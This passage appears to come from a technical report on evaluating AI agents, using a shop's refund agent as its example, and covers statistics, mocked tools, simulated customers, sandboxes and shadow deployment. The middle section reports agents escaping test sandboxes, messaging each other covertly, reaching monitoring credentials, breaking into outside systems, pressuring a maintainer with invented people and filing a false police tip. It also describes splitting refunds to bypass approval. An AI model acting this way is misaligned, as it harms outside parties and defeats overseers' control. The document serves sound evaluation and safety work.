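The observed gap of 0.04 is smaller than one standard error, so it could easily be due to chance. The 95 per cent confidence interval ranges from the served model being about 4 percentage points better to 12 points worse.

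To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a true gap of this size, at the usual 5 per cent significance level, the shop needs

$$n \approx \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,(0.92 \times 0.08 + 0.88 \times 0.12)}{0.04^2} \approx 880$$

runs with each model. Detecting a gap half as large, between 92 and 90 per cent, would take about 3,200 runs each. A fault as severe as the one in Kimi K2's tool calls would show up within a few dozen.

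Giving both models the same cases helps, because some complaints are harder than others, but 100 cases are still too few here. Even if the served model failed the same eight cases as the evaluated model and four more, the difference could easily be chance. When two equally reliable models differ on four cases, one of them fails all four one time in eight.

The shop also has to state how large a drop it will accept at each gate. "No significant difference" is a poor criterion, because a team could meet it by running very few tests. If the shop can tolerate a drop of 5 points, it should require the whole confidence interval to stay within that limit. The result of 92 against 88 would fail, because its interval extends to a drop of 12 points.

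Some requirements should hold in every run, not just on average. After each run, the shop can check the payment records for duplicate refunds or refunds made without a manager's approval, whatever steps the agent took.

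## How well do mocked tools and simulated users predict an agent's behaviour in service?

A shop can test its refund agent with mocked tools and simulated customers before deploying it. These tests are cheap, reveal many faults and can help a team choose between versions of an agent. They are much less reliable for predicting how often the agent will succeed in service.

### Four ways to build a mocked tool

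| Type of mock | Where its replies come from | Typical error in a refund test |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed | A programmer writes one reply for each tool | The order still shows no refund after the agent has issued one |
| Recorded | The mock finds a similar past request and returns the reply it received | An unusual request gets the reply to an ordinary one |
| Stateful program | A small program updates its own database after each call | The program lacks a rule that the real tool has |
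| Language model | A model reads the tool's description and invents a reply in the right format | The reply looks right but contradicts an earlier one |

Mocked tools that give fixed replies can make a good agent look bad. Suppose the refund tool always reports success and the order tool always shows a kettle order as not refunded. The agent refunds £40, checks the order, and sees no refund. If it tries again, the test records a duplicate payment that the mock caused, whereas an agent that never checks its work would pass.

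Recorded replies are real, but they cover only what has already happened. *MIRAGE* (Zhang, 2026) describes a demonstration shop whose payment service declines any charge above $100. The recordings contained no declined charges, so a mock that replayed them approved a charge of $100.01. Across 110 test scenarios in three demonstration systems, replay almost never reproduced the values the real service would have returned. Zhang chose errors and boundary cases that the recordings did not cover, and many recordings lacked the text of the replies, so replay would do better on routine requests.

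A stateful imitation of a tool keeps track of what the agent has done, such as issuing a refund, but its developers still have to find out how the real tool behaves. *ClawsBench* (2026) built imitations of five office services, including Gmail and Slack, and compared the imitations' replies with recordings from real accounts. It reports fixing 11 recurring types of bug in the imitations and documents 65 quirks of the real services.

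Mocked tools need realistic error messages. *MCP-Persona* (2026) compared mocks of 14 tools from Lark, a workplace app, with 50 recorded uses of the real tools, 25 of which had failed. A simple mock returned generic errors where the real server gave specific codes. A refund agent that receives only "error" can't tell whether the refund has already been made or the service is unavailable, and it should try again later only in the second case.

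Language models make it practical to imitate many tools at once. *Evaluating LLMs as Agentic Workflow Executors in Real-World Customer Support Skills* (2026) uses a language model to stand in for 281 tools from a production catalogue. The simulator in *SynthTools* (2025) also gives the model a description of the current state, so that its replies can reflect earlier events.

Even with that information, models often get the consequences of a call wrong. Liu, Hui and colleagues (2026), in *EnvSimBench*, gave seven models the data before a tool call and the tool's own code, and asked them to predict the tool's reply and the resulting changes to the data. When the call changed nothing, the models got the data right at least 99 per cent of the time. When it did change something, they got every value right in only 10 to 23 per cent of cases. These figures overstate the problem, because some values,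 such as the exact time of an update, could not be predicted. But models also invented facts. One reported that a task was already complete when the data in its prompt listed it as in progress.

These errors are hard to notice. On calls that should have made three or more changes, four of the seven models still gave a perfectly correct reply in 50 to 64 per cent of the cases where they got the data wrong. A refund is this kind of call, since it can change the payment record, the order, the stock count and the customer's balance. The agent would read "refund issued" and only run into the contradiction several steps later. All seven models predate the current generation, so newer ones may do better.

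### Faults that an obliging mock hides

To test how the refund agent handles faults that never occur with a mock that always succeeds, the tester needs a mock that keeps a true record of payments, separate from what it reports to the agent.

| Fault | What happens to the money | What the agent receives | What it should do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timeout after payment | £40 goes out | An error | Check the payment record and stop |
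| Timeout before payment | Nothing goes out | The same error | Check the payment record and try again |
| Partial write | £40 goes out, but the order does not show it | "Success" | Tell a member of staff that the records disagree |

The tester needs both kinds of timeout, because the agent receives the same message in each. An agent that always retries would pass the test in which no money went out, and one that always gives up would pass the test in which it did. The partial write looks like the mistake in the fixed mock, where an order shows no refund even after a refund succeeds, but it is a fair test because the agent can check the payment record to see what happened.

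The mock also has to treat duplicate requests as the real payment company does. Some payment systems recognise a repeated request only if it carries the same reference as the original. If the mock instead rejects every second refund for the same order, testers won't notice when the harness creates a new reference for each attempt, which could lead to duplicate refunds in service.

### From ToolEmu and τ-bench to tests with real people

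ToolEmu, an early system for testing whether agents would do anything risky, used a language model to imitate tools from written descriptions. According to Zhang, its developers checked that the simulated replies were plausible but did not compare them with those of real services. Later work such as *EnvSimBench* and *MIRAGE* made that kind of comparison.

The first version of τ-bench, published in 2024, added a customer simulated by a language model. The benchmark has 115 tasks for a shop's support agent and 50 for an airline's. In each task, the simulated customer receives a goal and chats with the agent, which uses tools to read and change a database. The agent passes if the final database exactly matches the expected one and its messages contain the required information. A successor, τ²-bench, lets the simulated customer use tools too.

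In 2026, two groups of researchers replaced τ-bench's simulated customers with people. For *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) recruited 451 participants to play the customers in all 165 tasks and compared them with 31 simulators. The same agent succeeded in 63.6 per cent of tasks with people. It did better with most general-purpose models as customers, succeeding in 77.8 per cent of tasks with the most favourable model.

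Simulated customers were easier to deal with than real ones. People wrote short messages 29 per cent of the time, compared with 1 per cent for the model GPT-4o, and were polite in 15 per cent of their messages, compared with 49 per cent for GPT-4o. Simulators also tended to supply names and order numbers without being asked, and to complain less when the agent made a mistake. In a small trial, telling simulators to behave more like people improved some of these habits but made the overall match worse.

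The choice of simulator also affects an agent's measured success rate. In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) kept the agent the same and changed only the model that played the customer. The agent's success rate on the shop tasks ranged from 67 to 76 per cent. A team that changed simulators between tests could mistake a difference of that size for an improvement in its agent.

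Seshadri and colleagues then had people in four countries try 18 of the tasks. On tasks where the agent had succeeded 60 per cent of the time with simulated customers, it succeeded only 39 per cent of the time with Americans. On tasks where it had always failed, it succeeded 31 per cent of the time. Some of that rise from zero is probably chance, because the researchers had picked those tasks because the agent had failed them five times in a row, and there were only three tasks at each level of difficulty.

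The agent also succeeded less often with speakers of African American Vernacular English (39 per cent of conversations) than with speakers of Standard American English (51 per cent). The simulator's average error was larger for the first group, at 20 percentage points compared with 12. A shop that tested only with simulated customers could miss the difference in success rates.

τ-bench's automatic scoring often disagreed with the participants as well. They considered a third of the conversations that passed to be unsuccessful or only partly successful, and 71 per cent of those that failed to be successful. Neither judgement is always right. A customer who receives a refund that the rules forbid may be delighted, while a correct database says nothing about whether the customer understood the agent's messages.

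### Nubank's comparison with live service

The most direct evidence on a business agent comes from *Screen Before You Serve* (Alcobaça, Rossell and colleagues, 2026), which describes how the digital bank Nubank tests support agents for bank cards with a simulator called Snowglobe. Two of the paper's authors work for Guardrails AI, which makes Snowglobe.

Snowglobe generates simulated customers from a description of the agent and its tools, and can also use past conversations. Each customer has a goal and replies to what the agent writes. When the agent calls a tool that could change records, Snowglobe intercepts the call, and the model playing the customer makes up the result. The model follows rules about how the tools relate so that, for example, a card's status stays the same between two checks unless something has happened to change it.

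Nubank tested the simulator on four versions of its Card Delivery agent that had already served customers. For each version, it compared 250 simulated conversations with 1,000 real ones that it had not used to set up the simulator. A language model checked every conversation for five kinds of failure, such as mishandling a replacement card. The table gives the average failure rate and also covers a simpler simulator made of two directly prompted language models.

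| Version | Real conversations | Snowglobe | Simpler simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40.8% | 33.1% | 45.3% |
| 2 | 43.7% | 55.6% | 43.2% |
| 3 | 36.3% | 33.8% | 37.9% |
| 4 | 29.7% | 30.3% | 45.7% |

Snowglobe correctly identified the best and worst versions, and its scores had a correlation of 0.74 with the live ones. Four versions form six pairs, and Snowglobe put five of them in the right order. Kendall's $\tau$, a measure of agreement between rankings, is the number of correctly ordered pairs minus the number of wrongly ordered ones, divided by the total:

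$$\tau = \frac{5 - 1}{6} \approx 0.67$$

This is encouraging but weak evidence. Of the 24 possible orders of four versions, four have at most one pair in the wrong order, so a random ranking would do at least this well one time in six. Snowglobe also showed almost no difference between versions 1 and 3, although version 3 was clearly better with real customers, and made version 2 look much worse than it was. The simpler simulator ranked the best version last, so a team can't assume that every simulator is good enough.

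The simulated customers used a median of 111 words per conversation, compared with 19 for real customers. Experts who read 50 real and 50 simulated conversations correctly identified 42 of the real ones and 35 of the simulated ones.

Nubank then used simulation to develop a broader agent, Card Management, aiming to reduce unnecessary transfers to human staff. The original design made such transfers in 22.4 per cent of simulated conversations. Three revisions were worse, and a fourth cut the rate to 16 per cent.

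In Nubank's live A/B test, which assigned customers at random to one of two agents, the new agent's customer score was 36.69 points higher than that of the old one, Card Delivery. The score is the percentage of customers who would recommend the service minus the percentage of detractors. The self-service rate, the share of sessions in which customers finished without asking for a person, rose by 4.9 percentage points. These are large improvements, but the test doesn't show how much of them came from simulation, because the new agent also handles more kinds of request and Nubank had no comparable agent developed without simulation.

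Nubank also used more than 16,000 simulated conversations to compare 29 configurations of open-weight models, which it could run itself. The tests showed that one server lacked a tool-call parser, the kind of fault that spoiled Kimi K2's results on vLLM. No configuration was best on every measure. Nubank chose a Qwen model, which left fewer conversations incomplete than the existing model but failed to retrieve the right information in 35.2 per cent of conversations, compared with 2.4 per cent for the existing model. Engineers reduced those failures by changing the prompt before the live test.

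With real customers, the Qwen model raised the self-service rate by 8.82 percentage points (95 per cent confidence interval 7.95 to 9.69). The customer score fell by 1.21 points, which could be chance. The simulation had therefore found a good candidate. It may also have ruled out better ones, but the rejected configurations never served customers, so their performance in service is unknown.

Alcobaça and colleagues state that their method stops at the tool boundary, so it does not test the software behind the tools, including its delays, stored data and side effects. For a refund agent, that excludes much of what could go wrong with a payment. A good score is evidence about how the agent talks and which tools it chooses, but not about whether the customer receives the refund exactly once.

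### Why customers have no equation of motion

Engineers can rely on a simulated car because they know the equations it follows and can measure the error, such as the 43 newtons of resistance missing from the cruise controller's test model. The car's air drag also stays the same when they install new control software, so a measurement made with the old version is still valid.

No equation predicts how a customer with a broken kettle will respond to an agent. Whether they send a photograph may depend on how the agent asks, how busy they are and how the last shop treated them. A new version of the agent asks differently, so conversations with the old version may not predict how customers will respond to the new one.

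Software at other firms follows exact rules, but the shop usually can't see them. Zhang tested how much this matters by having a language model imitate services with and without their source code. The model reproduced the important values in 93 per cent of scenarios with the code and 18 per cent without it. Using stronger models without the code helped only a little. The shop could supply the code for its own order system but not for the payment company's software, which may also change without notice. Websites that an agent visits pose the same problem.

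Researchers can fit a model to the behaviour of a whole population and measure the model's error. *MAS4BE* (Wang, Zhao and Ma, 2027) simulated about 20,000 merchants on an online sales platform, using the platform's own records. Over 28 days held out for testing, the predicted daily purchase rates had a correlation of up to 0.89 with the real ones. The system was built to plan sales calls and predicts how many merchants will buy, but a shop testing an agent also needs to know what a particular customer will write next.

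### Is a correct ranking enough?

A team choosing between two agents may not need accurate success rates. If simulated customers add 10 points to every agent's score, the better agent still comes first. Nubank uses this argument. Its simulator only has to reveal large differences between versions, and it relies on live tests for the rest.

The argument fails when the simulator's errors favour one agent. Suppose agent A does well when customers give their order number at the start but poorly when it has to ask, while agent B handles both situations. If 95 per cent of simulated customers give the number and only half of real ones do, the ranking reverses:

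| | Success with number | Success without number | Simulated customers | Real customers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 92% | 60% | 90% | 76% |
| Agent B | 88% | 84% | 88% | 86% |

This is a realistic danger, since simulators tend to volunteer such details. Zhou, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents*, tested whether existing quality checks would catch simulators with ten kinds of planted fault. The best checks caught six. All of them missed simulated users that favoured one agent, even though this changed the agents' scores and ranks. The researchers' own method caught all ten, but they had also designed the faults.

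They also compared six simulators with 351 real sessions in which people worked with agents on apps, games and other projects. The simulator that ranked agents most accurately was not the one that behaved most like real users. This supports part of the argument, because it suggests that a simulator can rank agents well without being lifelike. However, the researchers needed a ranking from real users to identify that simulator.

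Results from online shopping are mixed. Hut and Masoero (2026), in *Can AI Agents Simulate A/B Test Outcomes?*, used simulated customers to predict the results of 67 past tests of marketing banners at a large online retailer. The simulation predicted the direction of the effect correctly 70 per cent of the time. Always predicting an improvement would have been right 57 per cent of the time, and even a repeat of the same live test would have agreed with the original only 69 per cent of the time. Sixty-seven tests are too few to show that the simulation was more accurate than always predicting an improvement. It also greatly overestimated the size of the effects.

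*UserArena* (2026) compared simulated shoppers with one live test of two ways to rank products. The best simulator reproduced 71 per cent of the real effect, several others reproduced almost none, and two GPT-6 models overestimated it. These studies concern clicks on banners and products, which are simpler than a conversation about a refund.

Zhou, Sun and colleagues recommend using simulators for a broad comparison of agents, then having people repeat a smaller set of easy and hard tasks to see whether the ranking holds. That would help the shop choose an agent, but a release gate usually requires an error rate. If agent A pays 2 per cent of refunds twice and agent B pays 1 per cent twice, B ranks higher, but its error rate is still too high for release.

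For rare faults, the shop can combine a test result with its own records. Suppose mocked timeouts show that the agent requests a second refund after 5 per cent of timeouts in which the money has already gone out, and the payment records show that such timeouts affect 1 refund in 200. If the payment system doesn't block repeats, the expected rate of duplicate refunds from this cause is

$$0.05 \times \frac{1}{200} = 0.00025$$

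or 2.5 in every 10,000 refunds. The estimate assumes that the agent behaves the same way in the test as in service, which may not hold if it recognises the test. It also has to be recalculated when conditions change. If timeouts become ten times as common during the Christmas rush, the same agent will make 25 duplicate payments per 10,000 refunds.

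## What does a sandbox with real software add, and what must it contain?

A mocked refund tool contains only the rules its programmer knew about. A sandbox runs the shop's real order database and a test version of its payment software, so it can also expose rules and faults that nobody thought to imitate. An agent can do more in a sandbox than with mocks, so the tester has to keep its effects inside the sandbox. In 2026, agents under test at OpenAI, Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute acted on outside systems, and some took private data.

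### How to build a sandbox

The shop first needs an isolated computer. It could use a container or a virtual machine. A container packages the software for one task but shares the kernel, the core of the operating system, with the machine it runs on. A virtual machine imitates a whole computer and has its own kernel. An agent that finds a flaw in a shared kernel may be able to leave a container, whereas an agent in a virtual machine also has to get past the software that imitates the computer. Virtual machines are therefore usually safer for an agent that can write and run code.

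The shop then fills the database with invented customers and orders, including awkward cases such as a kettle bought with a gift card. It gives the agent an account with the same permissions it will have in service. An account with more permissions may lead to faults that could never occur in service, while one with fewer may hide faults that could.

The network should be closed unless the test needs a connection. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) sets out rules for outside organisations that test its unreleased models with reduced safeguards in cybersecurity. By default, the sandbox may connect only to the service that runs the model, and the keys for that service stay outside the sandbox. The tester must check this set-up before every evaluation.

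After each run, the tester restores a saved copy of the starting state. Otherwise, if the agent refunds a kettle in the first run, the second run starts with the refund already issued. The tester also logs every tool call, database change and network connection, and stores the logs where the agent can't alter them.

### What real software reveals

Suppose a customer has placed 23 orders and the kettle was the first. The shop's database returns 20 orders at a time, newest first. An agent that doesn't request the second page will tell the customer that the kettle order doesn't exist. A mock that returns every order at once would never expose this mistake.

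Real software also reveals problems that arise when tasks run at the same time. A customer who gets no reply in the chat window may send an email, and the harness may start a second copy of the agent. If both copies read the order before either has issued a refund, both see an unpaid claim for £40. The customer may then receive £80, depending on how the database and the payment software handle simultaneous requests. A programmer writing a mock could easily get that behaviour wrong.

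Cybersecurity benchmarks use real software for a similar reason: an agent can't find a flaw in a program that isn't there. Anthropic started with Cybench in February 2025, a set of 40 challenges in which an agent must break into a computer and retrieve a hidden piece of data called a flag. ExploitGym, a newer benchmark, has 898 tasks. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), at least one of the company's models had produced a correct answer to 700 of them by July.

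A correct answer does not prove that the agent found it in the intended way. Some agents worked out ExploitGym flags from the benchmark's public code, and OpenAI's version of the scoring program checked only the flag. The refund agent could also pass a test without doing the task as intended. If the harness blocks refunds above £100 until a manager approves, the agent could pay a £150 claim as two refunds of £75. The customer's final balance would be correct, and only the log would show that no manager had approved the payment.

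### The eight parts of a sandbox

Singh and colleagues treat a sandbox as a whole experiment, of which the isolated computer is only one part. They write it as

$$S = (U, E, B, C, M, I, A, R)$$

and illustrate the parts with a warehouse robot on a hardware-in-the-loop (HIL) stand. The last column applies the same scheme to the refund agent.

| Part | Warehouse robot | Refund agent |
|---|---|---|
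| $U$, system under test | The robot's controller | The model and the production harness |
| $E$, environment | A simulated warehouse with a real gripper and load | Order database, payment software, invented customers |
| $B$, boundary | A separate network and a guarded work area | A virtual machine with a closed network |
| $C$, inputs the tester controls | Positions of objects, added delays | Complaints, order histories, timeouts |
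| $M$, monitoring | Force and the timing of commands | Tool calls, payments, network traffic |
| $I$, intervention | A safety relay | A switch that stops the virtual machine |
| $A$, stored evidence | Measurements, controller version, gripper calibration | Logs, model version, the starting database |
| $R$, remaining risk | Contact with people, untested delays | Real customers, the live payment system |

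The stored evidence matters as much as the experiment. Without the robot's calibration file, a complete record of forces can't support a claim that its grip is safe. Similarly, 1,000 correct refunds are of little use to a shop that didn't record which model issued them.

For a claim that needs $k$ kinds of evidence with strengths $e_1$ to $e_k$, the weakest-link rule is

$$\text{strength of the claim} \le \min(e_1, e_2, \dots, e_k)$$

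Suppose the shop wants to claim that its agent will not refund anyone twice, and grades its evidence from 0 (none) to 3 (strong):

| Evidence the claim needs | What the shop has | Grade |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's response to timeouts | 500 timeouts without a second request | 3 |
| A complete record of payments | Logs from the payment software | 3 |
| Realistic payment software | The payment company's test version | 2 |
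| A wide enough range of cases | Only orders with one item, one customer at a time | 1 |

The average grade is 2.25, but the claim gets at most 1. Testing another 5,000 timeouts would not raise that limit, because the agent's response to timeouts is already the best-supported part. The shop could test larger orders and simultaneous customers, or it could narrow its claim to single-item orders handled one at a time. The narrower claim would get up to 2.

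The rule counts only the evidence a claim needs. For example, the claim about double refunds can be graded without knowing whether customers like the agent's emails. A claim that customers will understand the emails needs evidence from real customers, and since the sandbox has none, that claim gets 0 however well the software works. The minimum is only an upper limit on the grade, because a claim with four weak points deserves less confidence than a claim with one, although the rule may cap both at the same grade.

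### Does an agent have an emergency stop?

On the robot's stand, the safety relay trips if the gripper presses too hard. Like the power switch on other HIL rigs, it does not depend on the controller. The equivalent for an agent is a control it cannot alter rather than an instruction in the prompt. This could be a firewall, or a program on another computer that stops the virtual machine and cancels the agent's passwords.

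Another advantage of a relay over most software controls is that the robot's controller can't send it a message that changes how it works. A sandbox, by contrast, often has to supply the agent with things from outside, such as new software packages, through a service that reads the agent's requests. A flaw in that service may let the agent escape the sandbox.

### Agents that acted outside their tests

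OpenAI's sandboxes had an opening of this kind. They had no direct internet connection, but agents could install packages through an internal service that had one. From May 2026, agents in training runs found ways to make the service contact other websites for them, and they used it to leave messages for one another. An internal team noticed some of this in late May. In early July the agents overloaded the service, and the security team rebuilt it. The leaders handling the overload did not know about the messages, and cybersecurity tests resumed.

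By 8 July, agents working on ExploitGym were online again. While searching for the benchmark's answers, they broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private code repositories. In an update to its first public statement, OpenAI (2026) added that the models had used exposed passwords or keys to enter four accounts on other services.

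The agents also broke into OpenAI's research systems and read 956 stored secrets. According to Axios, these included credentials for the company's security monitoring tool, so the monitoring was not fully out of the agents' reach. OpenAI found no effect on customer data or its products.

Singh and colleagues distinguish harm to the outside world from corruption of the experiment, and the break-in at Hugging Face caused both. Once an agent looks for the answers, its results no longer measure how well it can find flaws in the assigned program. Agents that exchange messages are also not independent, so the statistics for repeated trials no longer apply.

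Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes tests of agents in environments built by an outside company, Irregular. According to the prompts, there was no internet access, but the test machines were online because of a misunderstanding between the two companies, so the agents could reach the internet without breaking out.

- Four runs of one test attacked a real company that shared its name with the fictional target. The agents took passwords and reached a database with several hundred rows of real data. Anthropic later added that records had been deleted.
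- In another test, the agent published a harmful software package in a public registry. It was available for about an hour, and 15 real systems installed it. The agent then used stolen credentials to enter a security company's systems.
- A third agent scanned about 9,000 possible targets and broke into one company's application. It stopped when it concluded that the target was real.

Anthropic at first considered these incidents closer to an operational failure than to a fault in the models, but it revised that view in September. The wrong connection was necessary for the harm but not sufficient, since the third agent showed that an agent could stop.

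The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, connected its agents to the internet so that they could download tools, as a human attacker would. AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs of a cybersecurity challenge with seven models. In 10 of the runs, agents took a total of 19 actions beyond the scope of the test. In the most serious, an agent tried to add malicious code to a public software project and invented several people to pressure the volunteer who maintains it. The volunteer refused the code, and AISI has found no resulting harm.

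Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that nine of the 10 runs involved the company's model Mythos 5. Those nine were 21 per cent of the model's 43 runs, but that rate is a poor estimate of how often the model would act this way in a fresh test, because some agents found and reused accounts and files that earlier agents had left online. AISI could reset its own machines between runs, but it could not reset the internet.

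All of these tests asked an agent to attack something, so they are poor evidence about an ordinary business agent. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) is more relevant to the shop because it includes everyday tasks on real websites, including some run by US government agencies. Anthropic found that its models had exploited a basic software flaw on a server, reached data without the required token or payment, and got around limits on their tool for fetching web pages. It judged the impact minimal and the behaviour much less serious than the earlier break-ins.

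In one of these cases, a small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, had to invent and carry out tasks on randomly chosen web pages. One page about an unsolved murder in Philadelphia had a police tip form. The model filled it in as if it were a witness and submitted it. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) quotes the company's explanation that the instructions banned logins, purchases and anything destructive but "did not rule out form submissions". The police system marked the tip as spam and never forwarded it to investigators, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). A refund agent that fills in forms could make the same kind of mistake without anyone asking it to attack anything.

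### How long detection took

| Incident | First known outside action | Discovery by the tester | What led to the discovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI and Hugging Face | 11 July (Hugging Face's servers) | 19–20 July | A security alert about OpenAI's own systems |
| Anthropic's first three | April | 24 July | A review of old test records |
| Anthropic's fourth | January | August | A further review |
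| AISI | 25 July | 28 July | An alert about unusual data transfers |
| False police tip | 18 July | 28 September | Anthropic's test logs |

Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026) gives the date when the police tip was discovered. The police learned of the tip only when Anthropic told them in October.

AISI was the fastest, isolating the machines within an hour of the alert. But the agents had already been active for three days, because AISI was monitoring its network in general and not this test as it ran. Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself and announced it on 16 July, before OpenAI knew that its own agents were responsible. Neither of the two companies Anthropic could reach about its first three incidents had noticed anything.

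Complete logs made the later discoveries possible, but someone still had to search them. Anthropic first reviewed 141,006 runs and found six in which an agent had broken into a real system. A tester who read 300 of those runs at random would have had about a 1 per cent chance of seeing any of the six. Anthropic also missed a group of tests that had been online, so the fourth incident stayed hidden until August. It then searched about 481 million records and found no other case as serious.

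### What the testers changed

Anthropic stopped its cybersecurity tests on the day it found the first signs of internet access. It acknowledged that it had relied mostly on one layer of defence, the configuration of the test environment. It added a program that examines tool calls during tests. If an agent tries to escape or unexpectedly gets online, the program blocks the call before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person. This is closer to the robot's safety relay than a later review of the logs would be, although the program has to recognise a dangerous action, while the relay only has to measure a force.

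Anthropic's requirements for outside testers go further. Before a test begins, the model should look for ways out of the sandbox, under close supervision, without internet access and ideally inside a second sandbox. Each prompt must state what the agent may and may not touch. Anthropic recommends writing "You should not access the internet" instead of "You do not have internet access", because the second sentence would be false if someone misconfigured the network. A monitor with a copy of these limits must watch every run.

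OpenAI now requires monitoring of the model's written reasoning whenever its more capable models use tools in training or evaluation. It ran its current monitor on the old records and found that it would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. The company also expects staff to pause the activity after a severe alert if they can't establish within 30 minutes that it was a false alarm. This time limit addresses a separate failure from the missing monitor, because the tests had continued after a team saw warning signs in May.

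AISI now has to justify internet access for each test, and open access is no longer standard in its cybersecurity work. In October, Anthropic switched off live internet access in all its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring reliably catches such behaviour, according to Bot Mutiny and Rijo's *Anthropic cuts web access in all internal tests after 4 Claude workarounds* (2026).

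### How much of the outside world does a test need?

AISI connected its agents to the internet because a test on a closed network could underestimate what an attacker with internet access can do. The open connections also produced evidence that earlier tests had not. Anthropic writes that its checks before release gave no warning of misbehaviour this severe. But the companies and volunteers affected had not agreed to take part.

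A tester can often get most of the evidence from a much smaller opening. If agents need software packages, the tester can copy a fixed set into the sandbox beforehand, and then no service has to fetch anything while the agent is running. The agent loses the ability to install something unexpected, which matters for a test of hacking skill but hardly at all for refunds. The shop can consider each connection separately:

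| Connection | What the shop could learn | What could go wrong | Safer version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payment company | Its real error messages and rules for repeated requests | Someone installs the live key, and the agent pays out real money | The company's test service, with no live keys in the sandbox |
| Email | Whether messages arrive and display properly | An invented customer has a real person's address | A mail server that delivers only to the shop's own inboxes |
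| Courier's website | Whether the agent understands tracking information | The agent files a claim for a parcel that never existed | Saved copies of the tracking pages |

The safer versions are less realistic. For example, the shop can't tell from saved tracking pages that the courier has redesigned its site. It could check for a redesign with a program that only reads the live page, without connecting the agent.

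Choosing tasks involves a similar trade-off. Anthropic asks its partners to confirm that every task can be solved, because agents often look for another way when the intended one doesn't work. The incidents support this advice. During the Hugging Face incident, 93 per cent of the ExploitGym tasks that OpenAI's agents discussed in their messages were among the 198 that no OpenAI model had solved. In some of AISI's runs, a faulty prompt led the agent to conclude that it could not succeed within the rules, but agents also broke the rules when the instructions were correct.

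However, a shop that tests only solvable tasks won't learn what its agent does when it should give up. Customers will ask for refunds that the rules forbid, and the payment system will sometimes be down. Anthropic has since added a task with no permitted solution to its pre-release tests. The shop can do the same in its most tightly closed sandbox by sending a valid £150 claim when no manager is available to approve it. A good agent would tell the customer about the delay and leave the claim for the manager. If the agent instead tries two payments of £75, or looks for another account that can pay, the attempt will appear in the logs even though the sandbox has no connection to the outside.

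## Can an agent be tested on live work before it is allowed to act?

A closed sandbox contains no real customers, so the shop can only find out how its refund agent handles them by using real conversations. The shop can do this in four ways, each giving the agent more freedom than the last. In the table, the candidate is the new version under test, and the incumbent is whatever handles complaints now, either an older agent or the shop's staff.

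| Method | What is real | What can go wrong | What the shop learns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replay | Past messages and records | The customer's next message answers the incumbent | What the candidate would do at a given point in a conversation |
| Shadow deployment | Today's messages and records | The same, and the candidate reads private data | Whether the candidate copes with current requests at normal speed |
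| Approval mode | Also the effects of each approved action | Staff approve proposals without checking them | Which proposals staff accept, and how customers respond |
| Canary release | Everything, for a small share of customers | Wrong refunds and emails | How the candidate performs on its own |

### The customer answers the incumbent

In replay and shadow deployment, only the incumbent acts. Suppose the incumbent asks the customer with the broken kettle for a photograph, while the candidate would have refunded £40 at once. The customer sends the photograph, and the shop never learns what would have happened after a refund.

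The harness can continue the test in two ways. If it keeps the candidate's proposal in the conversation history, the history contains a refund that the order doesn't show, and the shop learns little from the candidate's later steps. If it replaces the proposal with the incumbent's request for a photograph, the history makes sense again and the shop can score the candidate's next decision. But the shop is then testing separate decisions in situations that the incumbent created, so it can't see how the candidate would handle the results of its own earlier mistakes.

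How often this matters depends on the length of the task. If the two versions agree on 98 per cent of steps, and disagreements are independent, the chance that they stay on the same path for 40 steps is

$$0.98^{40} \approx 0.45$$

| Steps in the task | Same path, with 98% agreement per step | Same path, with 99.5% agreement per step |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 98% | 99.5% |
| 5 | 90% | 98% |
| 10 | 82% | 95% |
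| 40 | 45% | 82% |

A simple refund may take five steps. Huo and colleagues note that agents repairing software often take more than 40, and that an early mistake can spread through later ones. With 98 per cent agreement at each step, a 40-step task stays on the shared path for 27 steps on average. The shop therefore gets the least evidence about the end of a task, where an agent is most likely to pay a refund or send a final email.

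In practice, disagreements probably cluster in difficult cases. If so, more tasks would stay on the same path than the formula predicts, but the shop would most need to see the ones that leave it.

Shadowing works well for an agent that makes one decision per case, such as sending each complaint to the right department, because no later step depends on its choice. It also works for an agent that only reads, because the shop can run the candidate's searches for real and check its summary against the records. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) recommends shadow deployment for high-risk uses in clinical software, where it can measure factual accuracy without putting patients at risk.

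*Mechanizing the User's Eye* (2026) describes a program in live use that monitors an agent's output. One of its rules treats repeated boilerplate as a sign of fabricated content. On its first day in shadow mode, the rule raised a false alarm about star ratings, which repeat for legitimate reasons. The developers corrected the rule that day, and the next 26 days passed without an alarm. By the rule of three, that record is still compatible with false alarms as often as about one day in nine. It also doesn't show that the monitor would detect a real fault. Testing that requires a separate trial with deliberately planted faults.

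The shop learns much less from shadowing an agent that negotiates with customers or retries payments, because each step changes what the next one should be. Shadowing can still catch faults that appear within a step or two. Qin and colleagues estimated that without the shadow stage, about 6 per cent of the upgrades activated on their simulated robot arm would have led to unsafe behaviour, compared with none under the full procedure. They calculated this from recorded runs instead of repeating the whole experiment.

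### OpenAI's simulated deployments

OpenAI avoids the problem of separating paths by stopping after one response. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) took past ChatGPT conversations, cut each one off after a user message, and had a candidate model write the next reply. In early experiments, continuing for several turns did not noticeably improve the forecasts.

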